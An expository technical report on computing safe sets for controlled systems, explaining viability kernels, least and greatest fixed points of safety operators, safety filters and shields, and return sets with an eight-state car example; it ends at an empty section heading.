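# Choosing between least and greatest fixed points when learning safe sets

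## Safe sets and why their equation has several solutions

A safe set is a collection of states from which a system can avoid failure indefinitely. Control engineers compute such sets for cars, aircraft and robots. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from the results of its actions, train neural networks to recognise them. Most of these methods rest on one rule: a state is safe if it is not a failure and some action leads from it to a safe state. The word "safe" appears on both sides of this rule, so the rule is an equation whose unknown is a set. The usual way to solve it is to guess a set and apply the rule repeatedly until the set stops changing. The equation often has more than one solution. The empty set is always a solution, because if no states are safe, no state can lead to a safe one.

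### Allowed states that are already doomed

A state is a complete description of the system at one moment. For a car on a straight road, position and speed are enough. In each state the controller picks an action, which takes the system to its next state. Some states are failures, such as contact with a wall, and the rest form the allowed set K.

A state can belong to K even though failure is already unavoidable. *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a car one metre from a wall and heading for it at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything, so the state is allowed, but no action prevents the crash. The paper describes such states as "doomed to fail", and a state as "persistently safe" if some course of action avoids failure at all times.

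How much of K is doomed depends on the brakes. A car that can only brake, with a steady deceleration a, needs a distance of v²/2a to stop from speed v. At 100 miles per hour and 8 metres per second squared, that is about 125 metres, so every position in the last 125 metres of open road is doomed at that speed. The doomed set consists of such states and the failures themselves. Using K as the safe set would label all these doomed states safe, and each such label is a permissive error. Labelling a safe state unsafe is a conservative error.

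A set of allowed states is control invariant if, from any state in it, some choice of actions can keep the system in the set forever. The viability kernel is the largest control invariant set inside K. A largest one exists because any union of control invariant sets is also control invariant. From each state in the union, the controller can follow the plan for one of the original sets that contains that state. The doomed set is the complement of the viability kernel.

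*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) gives three names for the same set: the largest controlled invariant set in control theory, the viability kernel in viability theory, and the winning region in a safety game, which the controller wins by never failing. The losing set is the complement of the winning region.

### The one-step operator

For any set S, let Pre(S) be the set of states from which some action leads into S. The one-step safety operator is

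F(S) = K ∩ Pre(S).

Pre takes a set of states S and returns the allowed states from which some action leads into S. Below, each action has one known result. Systems with disturbances need a stricter Pre, which returns only the allowed states from which a single action leads into S whatever the disturbance. For systems with random outcomes, *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) requires an action that leads into S with probability one.

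A set S is control invariant exactly when S ⊆ F(S). If the inclusion holds, every state in S is allowed and has an action that leads back into S, so the controller can keep the system in S forever. Conversely, if some choice of actions keeps the system in S forever, the first of those actions must lead back into S. Order theorists disagree on what to call such sets. Kori, Urabe and colleagues (2022), in *The Lattice-Theoretic Essence of Property Directed Reachability Analysis*, call S a postfixed point when S ⊆ F(S), whereas Cousot and Cousot (1979), in *Constructive Versions of Tarski's Fixed Point Theorems*, call it a prefixed point. This report uses "post-fixed" as Kori and colleagues do, but the inclusion is a more reliable guide than the term when reading across the two literatures.

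A fixed point of F is a set S with F(S) = S. It is control invariant because S ⊆ F(S). The reverse inclusion, F(S) ⊆ S, means that no allowed state outside S has an action that leads into S. Control invariance rules out permissive errors, so any wrong solution of the exact equation is wrong on the conservative side. Permissive errors have other sources, such as sets that do not yet solve the equation.

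Bertsekas (1972), in *Infinite-Time Reachability of State-Space Regions by Using Feedback Control*, uses a slightly different operator, R(Z) = Z ∩ Pre(Z), which has Z in place of K. He proves that the controller can hold the state in Z forever, from every starting point in Z, if and only if R(Z) = Z. Every control invariant subset of K is therefore a fixed point of R, but only some of them are fixed points of F. Wang and Zhang note that the two operators produce the same sequence of sets when the iteration starts from K. The sequences can differ for other starting sets, because R can only remove states and F can also add them.

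### Eight states and four solutions

A system with eight states is enough to show the difficulty. The right-hand column is only an aid to memory.

| State | Its actions lead to | Picture |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | parked |
| 2 | 1 | braking, with room to stop |
| 3 | 2 or 4 | a junction |
| 4 | 5 | half of a circular track |
| 5 | 4 | the other half |
| 6 | 7 | too fast, two steps from the wall |
| 7 | 8 | too fast, one step from the wall |
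| 8 | – | the wall: failure |

The allowed set is K = {1,2,3,4,5,6,7}. A fixed point is a set S that satisfies F(S) = S, which gives one condition per state. State 7 belongs to S only if 8 does, and 8 cannot, because it is a failure state and F(S) never contains one. S therefore excludes 7, and also 6, whose only action leads to 7. State 1 leads only to itself, so its condition holds whether or not it is in S. State 2 belongs to S exactly when 1 does. S can contain both 4 and 5 or neither. State 3 belongs to S when 2 or 4 does.

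That leaves two free choices, whether to include 1 and whether to include the pair 4 and 5. They give four fixed points:

- the empty set;
- {1,2,3};
- {3,4,5};
- {1,2,3,4,5}.

Of the four solutions, only {1,2,3,4,5} is the viability kernel. The car can park or circle forever from each of these states, but it cannot avoid the wall from 6 or 7. The other three solutions pass every one-step check in the equation but leave out safe states.

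The equation can have several solutions because of loops. Each loop inside K supports itself, so a solution can include it, or leave it out if it has no outside support. If the allowed states of a finite system contain no loop, every path ends in failure or a dead end, and the empty set is the only solution. Any finite system worth controlling has at least one loop, which may be just a single state where the system can stay.

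The example also shows that a control invariant set need not be a fixed point. The set {1} is control invariant because a parked car stays parked, but it is not a fixed point. State 2 is outside the set and can reach it, so F({1}) = {1,2}. Of the system's ten control invariant sets, counting the empty set, six are not fixed points of F for this reason. Castellano and colleagues prove a matching result for their own safety equation. Each solution, except one in which everything is unsafe, describes a control invariant set that no trajectory can enter from outside. They call such sets "maximal", which does not mean largest, since {1,2,3} and {3,4,5} are both maximal in their sense and neither is the largest.

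### Why a largest solution exists

Sets of states are ordered by inclusion, so S is below T when S ⊆ T. Some sets are not comparable, such as {1,2,3} and {3,4,5}. But any family of sets has a least upper bound, which is its union, and a greatest lower bound, which is its intersection. An ordered collection in which every family has both bounds is called a complete lattice. In the lattice of sets of states, the bottom element is the empty set and the top element is the set of all states.

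A map f on a complete lattice is monotone if it preserves the order, so that S ⊆ T implies f(S) ⊆ f(T). The operator F is monotone, because enlarging the target can only add states that reach it. This modest property is all that the central theorem needs. Tarski (1955), in *A Lattice-Theoretical Fixpoint Theorem and Its Applications*, proved that every monotone map on a complete lattice has a fixed point, and that its fixed points again form a complete lattice, with a least and a greatest member. He and Bronisław Knaster had proved in 1927 that monotone maps on sets have a fixed point, hence the usual name, the Knaster–Tarski theorem. The theorem also identifies the two extremes:

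- the greatest fixed point is the union of all sets S with S ⊆ F(S);
- the least fixed point is the intersection of all sets S with F(S) ⊆ S.

To prove this, let V be the union of all sets S with S ⊆ F(S). Each such S lies inside V, so monotonicity gives S ⊆ F(S) ⊆ F(V). Their union therefore also lies inside F(V), which means V ⊆ F(V). Applying F to both sides gives F(V) ⊆ F(F(V)), so F(V) belongs to the same family of sets, and hence F(V) ⊆ V. The two inclusions give F(V) = V. Every other fixed point also belongs to the family and so lies inside V, which makes V the greatest fixed point. Tarski obtained the least fixed point by the same argument with the order reversed.

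For safety, the family in the proof consists of the control invariant sets, and V is their union, so the greatest fixed point of F is the viability kernel. Ma (2026), in *Dynamical Packaging Systems*, gives this argument for the same operator and for two variants that require every successor of a state, not just one, to stay in the set. F excludes an allowed state with no successors, but the simplest "every successor" rule keeps it because it has no successor that could leave the set.

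If S ⊆ F(S), then S lies inside the greatest fixed point, a rule that *Fixpoint Theory* (Baldan, Eggert and colleagues, 2021) calls the coinduction proof principle. Applying F once can therefore show that a proposed set contains no doomed state, without computing the kernel. Showing that the set includes every safe state is harder, as the paper also notes.

The fixed points form a lattice, but the intersection of two fixed points need not be a fixed point. For example, {1,2,3} and {3,4,5} intersect in {3}, which is not even control invariant, because both actions at 3 lead out of it. State 3 is safe in {1,2,3} because the system can move to 2, and in {3,4,5} because it can move to 4, but the intersection contains neither 2 nor 4. The largest fixed point contained in both sets is the empty set. An engineer with two valid safe sets may take their union but cannot rely on their intersection,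 even though intersecting them looks like the cautious choice.

### Iterating from the top and from the bottom

The Knaster–Tarski theorem proves that a greatest fixed point exists. To find it, one applies F repeatedly. From K the eight-state example goes as follows:

- K = {1,2,3,4,5,6,7};
- F(K) = {1,2,3,4,5,6}, since the only action at 7 leads to the wall;
- F(F(K)) = {1,2,3,4,5}, since the only action at 6 leads to 7, which has just dropped out;
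- another application changes nothing.

No action leads into the empty set, so F(∅) = ∅ and the empty set is the least fixed point. An iteration that starts there never leaves it.

The descent from K works for a simple reason. F(K) lies inside K, so by monotonicity each set in the sequence lies inside the one before. Meanwhile the sequence can never fall below a fixed point. If S is a fixed point, then S ⊆ K, hence S = F(S) ⊆ F(K), and so on at every later step. If the sequence stops, it has stopped at a fixed point that contains all the others. (Starting from the set of all states, the true top of the lattice, costs one extra step here, since the first application of F gives K.)

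In a finite system, the sequence must stop. Ma bounds the number of strict deletions by the number of states in K, and a corridor of n states that ends at a wall requires n deletions. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) includes a finite version of the result as a lemma in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The lemma assumes an operator that only removes states, so it applies more directly to Bertsekas's R than to F.

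Wang and Zhang show that the set after k rounds contains exactly the states from which the controller can stay within K for the next k transitions. The set {1,2,3,4,5,6} is therefore correct for one transition, but it contains a permissive error, state 6, if it is taken as the set of states that are safe indefinitely. Stopping early always risks wrongly including states whose failure comes just after the k transitions checked.

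Infinite systems need an extra condition, which goes with the name of Stephen Kleene. Cousot and Cousot trace the iteration scheme to his first recursion theorem. In the form that Kori and colleagues give:

- If F preserves the unions of increasing sequences, the least fixed point is the union of ∅, F(∅), F(F(∅)) and so on.
- If F preserves the intersections of decreasing sequences, the greatest fixed point is the intersection of the sequence that starts at the top.

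For F, the condition from below holds automatically when each action has one known result, because an action that lands in a union of sets lands in one of them. This is little help, since the theorem then guarantees only the empty set. The condition from above is the useful one, but it can fail. Suppose a state s has infinitely many actions, one for each whole number n, and action n leads into a corridor that ends in failure after exactly n steps. Every corridor state drops out at some round, but s stays in at every round because a longer corridor always remains. The intersection of all the rounds is therefore {s}, which is not a fixed point, since no action at s leads back to s. Applying F once more, after infinitely many rounds, removes s. The controller at s can delay failure by any finite number of steps, chosen in advance, but cannot avoid it.

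Bertsekas found this behaviour in 1972 in a system whose state is a single real number. In one version of his example, the limit of the shrinking sets contains several points, but the controller cannot keep the state in the region forever from any of them. Cousot and Cousot give a general remedy for monotone maps that need not be continuous. They continue the iteration beyond the first infinite sequence of steps by intersecting all the sets so far and then applying F again. This process always reaches the fixed point, but nobody can run it on a computer.

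The workable remedy is to assume compactness, which roughly means that sets are closed and bounded. Wang and Zhang assume that K is closed, that the set of actions is closed and bounded, and that the (possibly random) outcome varies continuously with state and action. In their proof, they consider the actions that keep a given state inside the k-th set. These sets of actions are nonempty and each lies inside the one before, so compactness guarantees an action common to all of them, which keeps the state inside the limit. At state s above, the useful actions after k rounds are those numbered above k. These sets are also nonempty and nested, but no action belongs to all of them, so the proof doesn't work there. Bertsekas proved convergence under a similar assumption on pairs of states and controls, and remarked that the assumption holds trivially in any digital computer solution, where the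 sets are finite. This ensures convergence for the discretised system, but doesn't show that the discretised system resembles the original.

### The same problem from the doomed side

Many papers describe the kernel as a greatest fixed point, and others compute a least fixed point to solve what is plainly the same problem. They do not contradict each other. Define an operator on sets of doomed states:

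D(U) = failure states ∪ {states whose every action leads into U}.

D is also monotone. Iterating it from the empty set adds doomed states backwards from the wall, giving {8}, then {7,8}, then {6,7,8}, where it stops. These are the complements, in the same order, of the three sets in the descent from K. They match because a state is outside F(S) if it is a failure or if all its actions lead into the complement of S. So if U is the complement of S, then D(U) is the complement of F(S), and every fixed point of one operator is the complement of a fixed point of the other.

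| Fixed point of F (safe) | Its complement, a fixed point of D (doomed) | Safe states wrongly labelled doomed |
|---|---|---|
| {1,2,3,4,5}, the greatest | {6,7,8}, the least | none |
| {1,2,3} | {4,5,6,7,8} | 4, 5 |
| {3,4,5} | {1,2,6,7,8} | 1, 2 |
| ∅, the least | all eight states, the greatest | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |

Taking complements reverses inclusion, so the greatest safe set corresponds to the least doomed set. Likewise, the useless solution "nothing is safe" is the least fixed point of F, and its complement, "everything is doomed", is the greatest fixed point of D. "Least" and "greatest" are therefore ambiguous until one says whether the sets being compared are safe or doomed. A programmer who reads that safety needs a greatest fixed point, and then iterates D downwards from the set of all states, will never leave the useless solution.

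One way to choose between the least and greatest fixed points is to ask whether circular support should count. States 4 and 5 belong to the kernel because each leads to the other. That is a sound reason for a property of the form "failure never comes", since a car that circles forever never crashes, but not for one of the form "something eventually happens". Baldan and colleagues illustrate this with a Markov chain, a system that moves between states at random with fixed probabilities, and ask how likely each state is to reach a terminal state. Two of the states lead only to each other, so the right answer for both is zero. But the equation for the probabilities also has a solution that gives both the value one, with each value supported only by the other. The least fixed point excludes such support and the greatest allows it. Doom is a property of the "eventually" kind, so the least fixed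 point is the right one for D. It is also the right one for another set that engineers compute, the states that can get back to some known safe region.

A safety critic is a learned function that scores states or actions by whether failure can still be avoided. Whether the wanted solution of its equation is the largest or the smallest depends on the sign convention. Castellano and colleagues use 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe, so the largest solution marks everything unsafe and the wanted solution is the smallest. Other critics score distance from failure, with larger values for safer states, so the wanted solution is the largest. If the critic of Castellano and colleagues starts at zero everywhere, exact iteration matches the descent from K, because the values can only go up while the safe set shrinks.

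## Choosing the target: what the certificate will be used for

A set of states S guarantees safety if S ⊆ F(S), because by the coinduction argument S then lies inside the viability kernel. S does not have to be a fixed point of F.

Engineers can also build on a set W that they have already certified. A new set S then only needs to satisfy S ⊆ F(S ∪ W), because that gives S ∪ W ⊆ F(S ∪ W). In the eight-state example, {2} fails on its own but passes with W = {1}, since the car at 2 can brake into 1.

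Sets built from plausible formulas can fail the inclusion S ⊆ F(S). *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of constructing safe sets for a model car on a race track. One standard formula uses the car's distance from the track edge and the rate at which that distance changes, but ignores the limits on acceleration and steering. The resulting set contains many states outside the largest safe set, so by the coinduction argument it cannot satisfy the inclusion.

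The empty set also passes the test, so any check of the inclusion needs a separate check that the certificate isn't empty. A useful certificate must meet a second requirement, which depends on what the certificate is for.

### A filter that intervenes as little as possible

A safety filter sits between a controller and the machine. It lets an action through if the action leads into a chosen set S, and otherwise substitutes one that does. S must be control invariant, or the filter may run out of actions to substitute. Among control invariant sets, larger ones are better, because every action that leads into S also leads into any set that contains S. The viability kernel is the largest, and no sound filter can permit more, since an action that leaves the kernel leads to a state where failure is unavoidable.

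At state 3 of the example, the junction, a filter based on the kernel permits both turns. A filter based on {1,2,3} forbids the circular track, and one based on {3,4,5} forbids the road to the parking place. All three filters prevent every crash from state 3, but the two based on smaller sets each block a harmless action.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) applied this idea to learning agents through a filter called a shield. They computed the shield by solving a safety game in which the system picks actions and the environment picks any outcome that a simplified model of the surroundings allows. The system wins if play never reaches a failure, and its winning region is the viability kernel for the stricter Pre that systems with disturbances need. The shield permits exactly the actions that are sure to lead into the winning region. It can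 give the learner a list of these actions before each choice or correct the learner's choice afterwards.

One shielding example is a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow or run dry. The inflow is 1 to 2 litres per second when the valve is open, the outflow is 0 to 1 litre per second, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. Three seconds of inflow can add 6 litres, so opening the valve at 94 could bring the tank to 100 before the valve can close again. At 94 litres with the valve newly opened, the tank is not yet full, but the controller can no longer rule out an overflow. The state therefore has to record both the water level and how long the valve has held its setting, and the resulting game has 602 states.

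Alshiekh and colleagues call the shield's second property minimal interference. To prove it, they take any action the shield forbids and construct an environment that fits both the model and everything observed so far. In that environment, the action has a nonzero probability of causing failure, whatever the learner does later. The shield is therefore as permissive as the model allows, though a more precise model might permit more.

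A poor model can even make the greatest fixed point empty. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a point that circles the origin forever, with a disc-shaped obstacle in the middle. Every path that starts clear of the obstacle stays clear of it. The paper divides the plane into square cells of side 1 and calls a cell unsafe if any point in it may move to an unsafe cell. The iteration starts correctly, from all the allowed cells, but removes every one of them. When the paper describes the same system by angle and radius, the cells line up with the motion and the iteration removes nothing.

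The kernel, or largest control invariant set, also matters for performance. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) defines a perfect filter as one that leaves an action alone if it keeps the system in the kernel, and otherwise replaces it with an action that does. The paper proves that an agent can train behind such a filter without any information about it. If the agent's policy comes within ε of the best possible return in the filtered environment, then the policy and filter together come within ε of the best return that any safe policy achieves. The theorem assumes that a perfect filter exists and that every training episode starts inside the kernel. A filter based on a smaller set has no such guarantee, because it may block actions that the best safe policy uses.

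A filter that permits the most actions can still intervene abruptly, because a kernel filter may wait until the last moment at which an action can still prevent failure. Wang and colleagues warn that switching to a fallback controller at the boundary can produce erratic motion if the main controller keeps driving the system towards it. They describe an alternative that intervenes earlier but more smoothly, by limiting how fast the system may approach the boundary and making the smallest change to the proposed action that respects this limit.

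Filters of this kind are now available as software. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides shields as a mask that marks each action as permitted or forbidden at every training step. In its lava-grid test, an unshielded agent learned to earn a reasonable reward but kept breaking the safety rule throughout training. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) proposes filters for dialogue with generative AI, where a harmless-looking reply can also make a later failure unavoidable. In its hypothetical example, the filter rewords a reply to specify a microwave-safe bowl.

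### A proof about one fixed policy

Often nobody wants to override anything. The policy is final, the starting states are known, and the only task is to prove that the system never fails. Let Init be the set of starting states and Post(X) the set of states that the system can enter in one step from X under this policy. The reachable states are the least fixed point of

G(X) = Init ∪ Post(X).

Iterating G from the empty set gives Init, then adds the states one step away, then those two steps away, and so on. The policy is safe if all reachable states lie in K.

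A proof needs only an invariant, not the exact reachable set. An invariant is a set I that contains Init, lies inside K, and satisfies Post(I) ⊆ I. The first and last conditions together mean that G(I) ⊆ I. Kori and colleagues show that such a set exists if and only if the policy is safe. They also describe the evidence that a policy is unsafe, which is a finite chain of steps from a starting state to a failure. They analyse property directed reachability, a verification method that searches for both at once and uses partial results from each search to guide the other.

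The reachable set lies inside every invariant, so it is the tightest description of what the system does. Every invariant also has an upper bound. Let F_π be the version of F in which the policy π picks the action, so that every possible next state must lie in the set. Then I ⊆ F_π(I) means that I lies inside K and no step leaves I. An invariant satisfies both G(I) ⊆ I and I ⊆ F_π(I), so by the coinduction argument it lies inside the greatest fixed point of F_π, the largest safe set under this policy.

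Consider a program with an integer x that starts at 1, triples at every step and must never equal 0. Its reachable set is {1, 3, 9, 27, …}, and its largest safe set contains every integer except 0. The positive integers form an invariant between these two sets, and it is simpler to state than the reachable set, as x > 0. Not every set in between is an invariant. For example, the reachable set with only 2 added is not, because 2 triples to 6, which is outside the set.

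The eight-state system behaves the same way. Suppose the policy always goes from 3 to 2 and the car starts at 2. The reachable set is {1,2} and the largest safe set is {1,2,3,4,5}. Eight sets lie between them, including these two, but only four are invariants. The other four contain just one of the states 4 and 5, and the next step from that state leaves the set.

The largest safe set can be a poor target for such a proof. *Learning the Boundary of Inductive Invariants* (Feldman, Sagiv and colleagues, 2020) describes a system of true-or-false variables, some of which form a group J. All start true. A step can pass a false value from one member of J to another, turn two false members true, or change the variables outside J freely. The single failure state has one particular member of J false and everything else true. The reachable states are those in which every member of J is true, which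 a short formula can express. The largest safe set contains every state with an even number of false members in J, because no step changes an even number to an odd one. Writing this set as a list of alternatives, each a conjunction of conditions on single variables, takes a formula whose length grows exponentially with the size of J.

In other systems, it helps to enlarge the reachable set. *Computing Inductive Invariants of Regular Abstraction Frameworks* (2024) describes invariants by constraints that every step preserves. Each extra constraint can only shrink the described set, so the paper's learning algorithm stops adding constraints once they suffice to prove safety.

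This freedom suits machine learning. *Learning Invariants using Decision Trees* (2015) treats the search for an invariant as a classification problem, with reachable states as good examples and bad states as bad examples. Even if a classifier separates the sample correctly, we still have to check that Post(I) ⊆ I, since a set can contain all the reachable states and no bad states without being an invariant.

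Verifying one policy can also take much less computation than finding the kernel. Wang and colleagues used a grid of about 159 million points to compute a close approximation of the largest safe set for their five-variable race car. They put the grid method's practical limit at about six variables. Methods that follow a set of starting states forward under a fixed controller can scale polynomially with the number of variables, although their approximation errors can build up over time. The resulting proof holds only for that controller and those starting states.

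### Getting back to a known good state

Some users want more than the absence of failure. A drone operator may want the drone to be able to land at any time, and a laboratory may need its robot to return to a rest position between trials. Suppose a safe seed is given, a small set that is known to be control invariant. The return set contains the states that can reach the seed without leaving K. It is the least fixed point of

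H(S) = Seed ∪ F(S).

With seed {1}, where state 1 is the parked car, iteration from the empty set gives {1}, then {1,2}, then {1,2,3}, where it stops. The kernel is {1,2,3,4,5}, which adds the loop 4–5, where the car can circle forever without crashing but can never get back to the parking place.

Every return set is control invariant. The seed satisfies Seed ⊆ F(Seed), and monotonicity gives F(Seed) ⊆ F(R), where R is the return set. The equation R = Seed ∪ F(R) therefore reduces to R = F(R), so R is a fixed point of F and lies inside the kernel. *The method of characteristics revisited. A viability approach* calls the return set the viable-capture basin of the seed, a term from viability theory, which also gave the kernel its name. *From lakes and glades to viability algorithms* (2017) likewise notes that if the target is itself viable, every state in its capture basin can be kept within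 the constraints forever.

How much smaller the return set is than the kernel depends on the system and the seed. Heim, von Rohr and colleagues (2019) remark in *A Learnable Safety Measure* that the two sets often coincide in practice. Their condition for this is that the kernel is ergodic, meaning that every state in it can reach every other. They also give two examples where the sets differ. A walking robot whose path to its target is blocked can stay upright indefinitely, so its state is in the kernel but not in the return set. In the other example, a toy spaceship is pulled down by gravity that is stronger near the ground. In one low state, a single action lets it hover forever without crashing, but it can no longer climb. In the eight-state system, either adding a road from 5 to 2 or enlarging the seed to {1,4,5} would make the two sets equal.

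A filter based on the kernel interferes less than one based on the return set. At the junction, the return-set filter forbids the circular track, although the track is harmless. Such a filter is a bad choice for a system that normally operates in states from which it cannot return. Some systems also lack an obvious seed. The race car of Wang and colleagues must keep moving at 0.1 metres per second or more, so a parked state can't be the seed. Wang and colleagues instead use slow driving with the car pointing along the track or away from its edge.

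Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, measured how often three filters of the return type intervene. In their hallway test, a robot with a top speed of 1.5 metres per second must reach a goal while an obstacle as wide as the corridor repeatedly sweeps through at 3 metres per second. The seed consists of the goal and a side pocket where the robot can hide. All three filters use the same backup controller, which drives to the pocket, or stays near the goal once the robot is there. They differ in when the backup route has to be available:

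- Backup CBF keeps the robot in states from which the backup controller would succeed if it took over immediately. The robot's own controller acted unchanged on 28.8% of the steps.
- Model Predictive Shielding lets the robot's controller act for one more interval of 0.1 seconds if the backup would still succeed afterwards. The figure was 55.3%.
- gatekeeper looks up to 10 seconds ahead for a later moment at which the backup would succeed. The figure was 87.5%.

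Only gatekeeper got the robot to the goal. The figures are averages over five trials, and the test included no kernel filter. All the filters used the same seed and backup controller, so the wide spread in the figures comes from their switching rules. Backup CBF in particular accepts a smaller set than the full return set. The least fixed point of H allows any route to the seed, while Backup CBF allows only the route that one backup controller would take, starting at once and within a fixed time. Much of the interference from such filters may therefore come from a poor backup controller or a short look-ahead.

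In exchange, the return set guarantees recovery and gives some protection against omissions in the model. An agent that enters the loop 4–5 during training can never again collect data about states 1 to 3, which is why SafeMDP, an algorithm for safe exploration, requires a way back from each state it visits. The protection against omissions can be seen with an aircraft in a holding pattern, which resembles the loop 4–5 if the model leaves out fuel. Once fuel is included, the aircraft cannot circle forever, so the kernel shrinks. The return set would require a route to a runway even in the model without fuel.

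The second advantage is a finite witness for every state, a path to the seed. Anyone with an accurate simulator can check this path by running it to the end. In a finite system, a state in the kernel also has a finite witness, a path that leads into a loop. But in a continuous system the safe path may never repeat, so no finite simulation can confirm that it stays safe without a further argument about an invariant set.

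Oh and colleagues trained a simulated car on two driving tasks with five random seeds each. One filter used a neural network's estimate of the kernel. The other simulated each proposed action, followed by a fallback controller, and accepted the action only if the car came to a stop safely. The simulation filter allowed no violations, while the neural filter allowed some, though fewer than either of two unfiltered training methods. The simulation filter also matched the neural filter's total reward on one task and exceeded it on the other. A car with good brakes can stop from almost any safe state, so the return set probably leaves out few safe states here. The perfect kernel filter in their theorem is still better in principle, but in these experiments an exact check of a slightly smaller set worked better than an approximate check of the largest one.

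### The same operator from above and below

The greatest fixed point of H is again the viability kernel. Every fixed point T of H contains the seed, so the argument used for the return set gives T = F(T). Conversely, the kernel contains the seed and is a fixed point of F, so it is also a fixed point of H. The fixed points of H are therefore exactly the fixed points of F that contain the seed. With seed {1}, H has two fixed points, {1,2,3} and {1,2,3,4,5}.

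Iterating H from K removes 7 and then 6, and stops at {1,2,3,4,5}. Iterating it from the empty set stops at {1,2,3}. A programmer can therefore write the correct equation for "able to get home" but get the answer to a different question by starting from K. The seed rules out the empty solution, but iterating from K still keeps loops that have no route to the seed.

The table uses the eight-state system with seed {1}. In its second row, the policy goes from 3 to 2 and the car starts at 2.

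| Purpose | Fixed point | Correct start | Result of starting on the wrong side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override actions only when necessary | greatest of F: {1,2,3,4,5} | K, shrinking | From ∅: the empty set, which permits no action |
| Prove one policy safe from given states | least of G: {1,2}, or any invariant that contains it | ∅, growing | From all states: {1,2,4,5}, which includes a loop that the car never enters |
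| Guarantee a way back to the seed | least of H: {1,2,3} | ∅, growing | From K: {1,2,3,4,5}, which includes two states with no way back |

The error in the second row causes false alarms. If the loop that the car never enters contained a failure, the set would contain that failure too, and the proof would fail even though the policy is safe.

### Reach-avoid and stabilize-avoid problems

In continuous time, engineers usually state such goals as reach-avoid problems. Li, Gong and Herbert (2026), in *Solving Reach- and Stabilize-Avoid Problems Using Discounted Reachability*, define the reach-avoid set as the states from which a controller can bring the system to a target in finite time, without leaving the allowed set on the way, whatever a bounded disturbance does. Let ℓ be a function that is negative exactly on the target, and c one that is negative exactly on the allowed set. Leaving out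 the disturbance and the discount factor that they add, the value of a state x is

V(x) = the smallest achievable value of max{ℓ(x_t), max over s ≤ t of c(x_s)},

where x_t is the state at time t and the controller chooses both its actions and the time t. A negative value means that at some moment the system is in the target and has been in the allowed set throughout.

The guarantee holds only until the system reaches the target. As Li and colleagues point out, the system may afterwards leave the target or even the allowed set. In the example, if the target is {6}, iterating H from the empty set gives {6} and stops. A car in state 6 has reached its target without a crash, but it hits the wall two steps later.

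A stabilize-avoid problem closes this gap by requiring the system to stay in the allowed set for all time, reach the target in finite time, and then converge to a control invariant set inside the target. To solve it, Li and colleagues combine the reach-avoid calculation with a second function, which identifies states from which a controller can make the system converge exponentially to such a set. They tested the method on a model car with three state variables.

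Anyone who receives a reach-avoid set as a safety certificate should therefore check whether the target is control invariant and lies inside the allowed set. If both hold, the reach-avoid set is a return set, and the controller can keep the system safe after arrival by keeping it in the target. Otherwise the certificate guarantees safety only until the system reaches the target.

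## Choosing the starting point: shrinking the allowed states or growing a known safe set

Once a designer knows which fixed point to aim for, they next choose the starting set. Control engineers either start from all the allowed states and remove those with no safe successor, or start from a known safe set and add the states that can reach it. *On the Convergence of the Backward Reachable Sets* (2022) calls these the outside-in and inside-out algorithms.

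### The two procedures step by step

Shrinking works as follows:

1. Let S be K.
2. Remove from S every state that has no action leading into S.
3. Repeat step 2 until it removes nothing.

Growing works as follows:

1. Let S be the safe seed.
2. Add to S every allowed state that has an action leading into S.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing.

In symbols, shrinking replaces S with S ∩ F(S), and growing replaces S with S ∪ F(S). With exact calculations, both give the same sets as repeated application of F alone. In the eight-state example, with the parked car {1} as the seed, they run like this:

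| Pass | Shrinking from K | Growing from {1} |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | {1,2,3,4,5,6,7} | {1} |
| 1 | {1,2,3,4,5,6} | {1,2} |
| 2 | {1,2,3,4,5} | {1,2,3} |
| 3 | no change | no change |

If both methods stop after one pass, the shrinking set still contains the doomed state 6. The only action there leads out of the set, so a safety filter would have no action to permit. The growing set is {1,2}, which omits three safe states but contains no doomed ones, and a filter based on it always has an action to permit.

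The same holds in general. Every set in the shrinking sequence contains the viability kernel, but none before the last is control invariant. If one were, it would satisfy S ⊆ F(S), so the next pass would remove nothing and the process would already have stopped. Growing starts from a control invariant set, which satisfies S ⊆ F(S). Because F is monotone, F(S) ⊆ F(F(S)), so the next set is control invariant too. Growing is therefore an anytime algorithm, meaning that the user can stop it after any pass and build a controller from the result.

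The drawback is that growing ends at the return set, so it never adds the loop 4–5 unless the seed already contains it.

### Linear systems where shrinking never stops

In *Computing Robust Controlled Invariant Sets of Linear Systems*, Rungger and Tabuada (2016) study systems whose next state is Ax + Bu + w, where x is the state, u the control input, w a bounded disturbance, and A and B are fixed matrices. If K and the set of inputs are closed and bounded, the shrinking sets come arbitrarily close to the largest safe set but may never reach it.

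One of their examples has a triangle in the plane as its allowed set, with the lower edge at height 26. The disturbance pushes both coordinates by the same amount, at most 1 in either direction. Each pass raises the lower edge and leaves the other two unchanged. If the lower edge is at height c, the controller can keep the next state above it, whatever the disturbance, only from heights of at least (c + 53)/3. The edge therefore moves from 26 to 26.33, then to 26.44, and continues towards 26.5. Each pass closes two thirds of the remaining gap, so the edge never reaches 26.5. A state at height 26.49 stays in the set for three passes and is removed in the fourth. Whenever the process stops, the set still contains states just below 26.5 from which the controller cannot guarantee staying in the triangle indefinitely.

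*The Maximal Robust Positively Invariant Set for Linear Difference Inclusions* (2026) describes the same difficulty for a class of linear systems without a controller. If its algorithm reaches a preset limit on passes, the current set is only an outer approximation and may contain doomed states.

Exact answers can also take a long time to compute. *Verifying Control Invariance of H-Polytopes is coNP-Complete* (2026) considers polytopes, which are bounded regions with flat sides, described by linear inequalities. An algorithm that computed the largest safe subset of a polytope could also decide whether the polytope is control invariant, by checking whether its output equals its input. That decision is coNP-complete, so no algorithm can compute the largest safe subset in polynomial time for all such problems unless P = NP.

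### Growing from the origin

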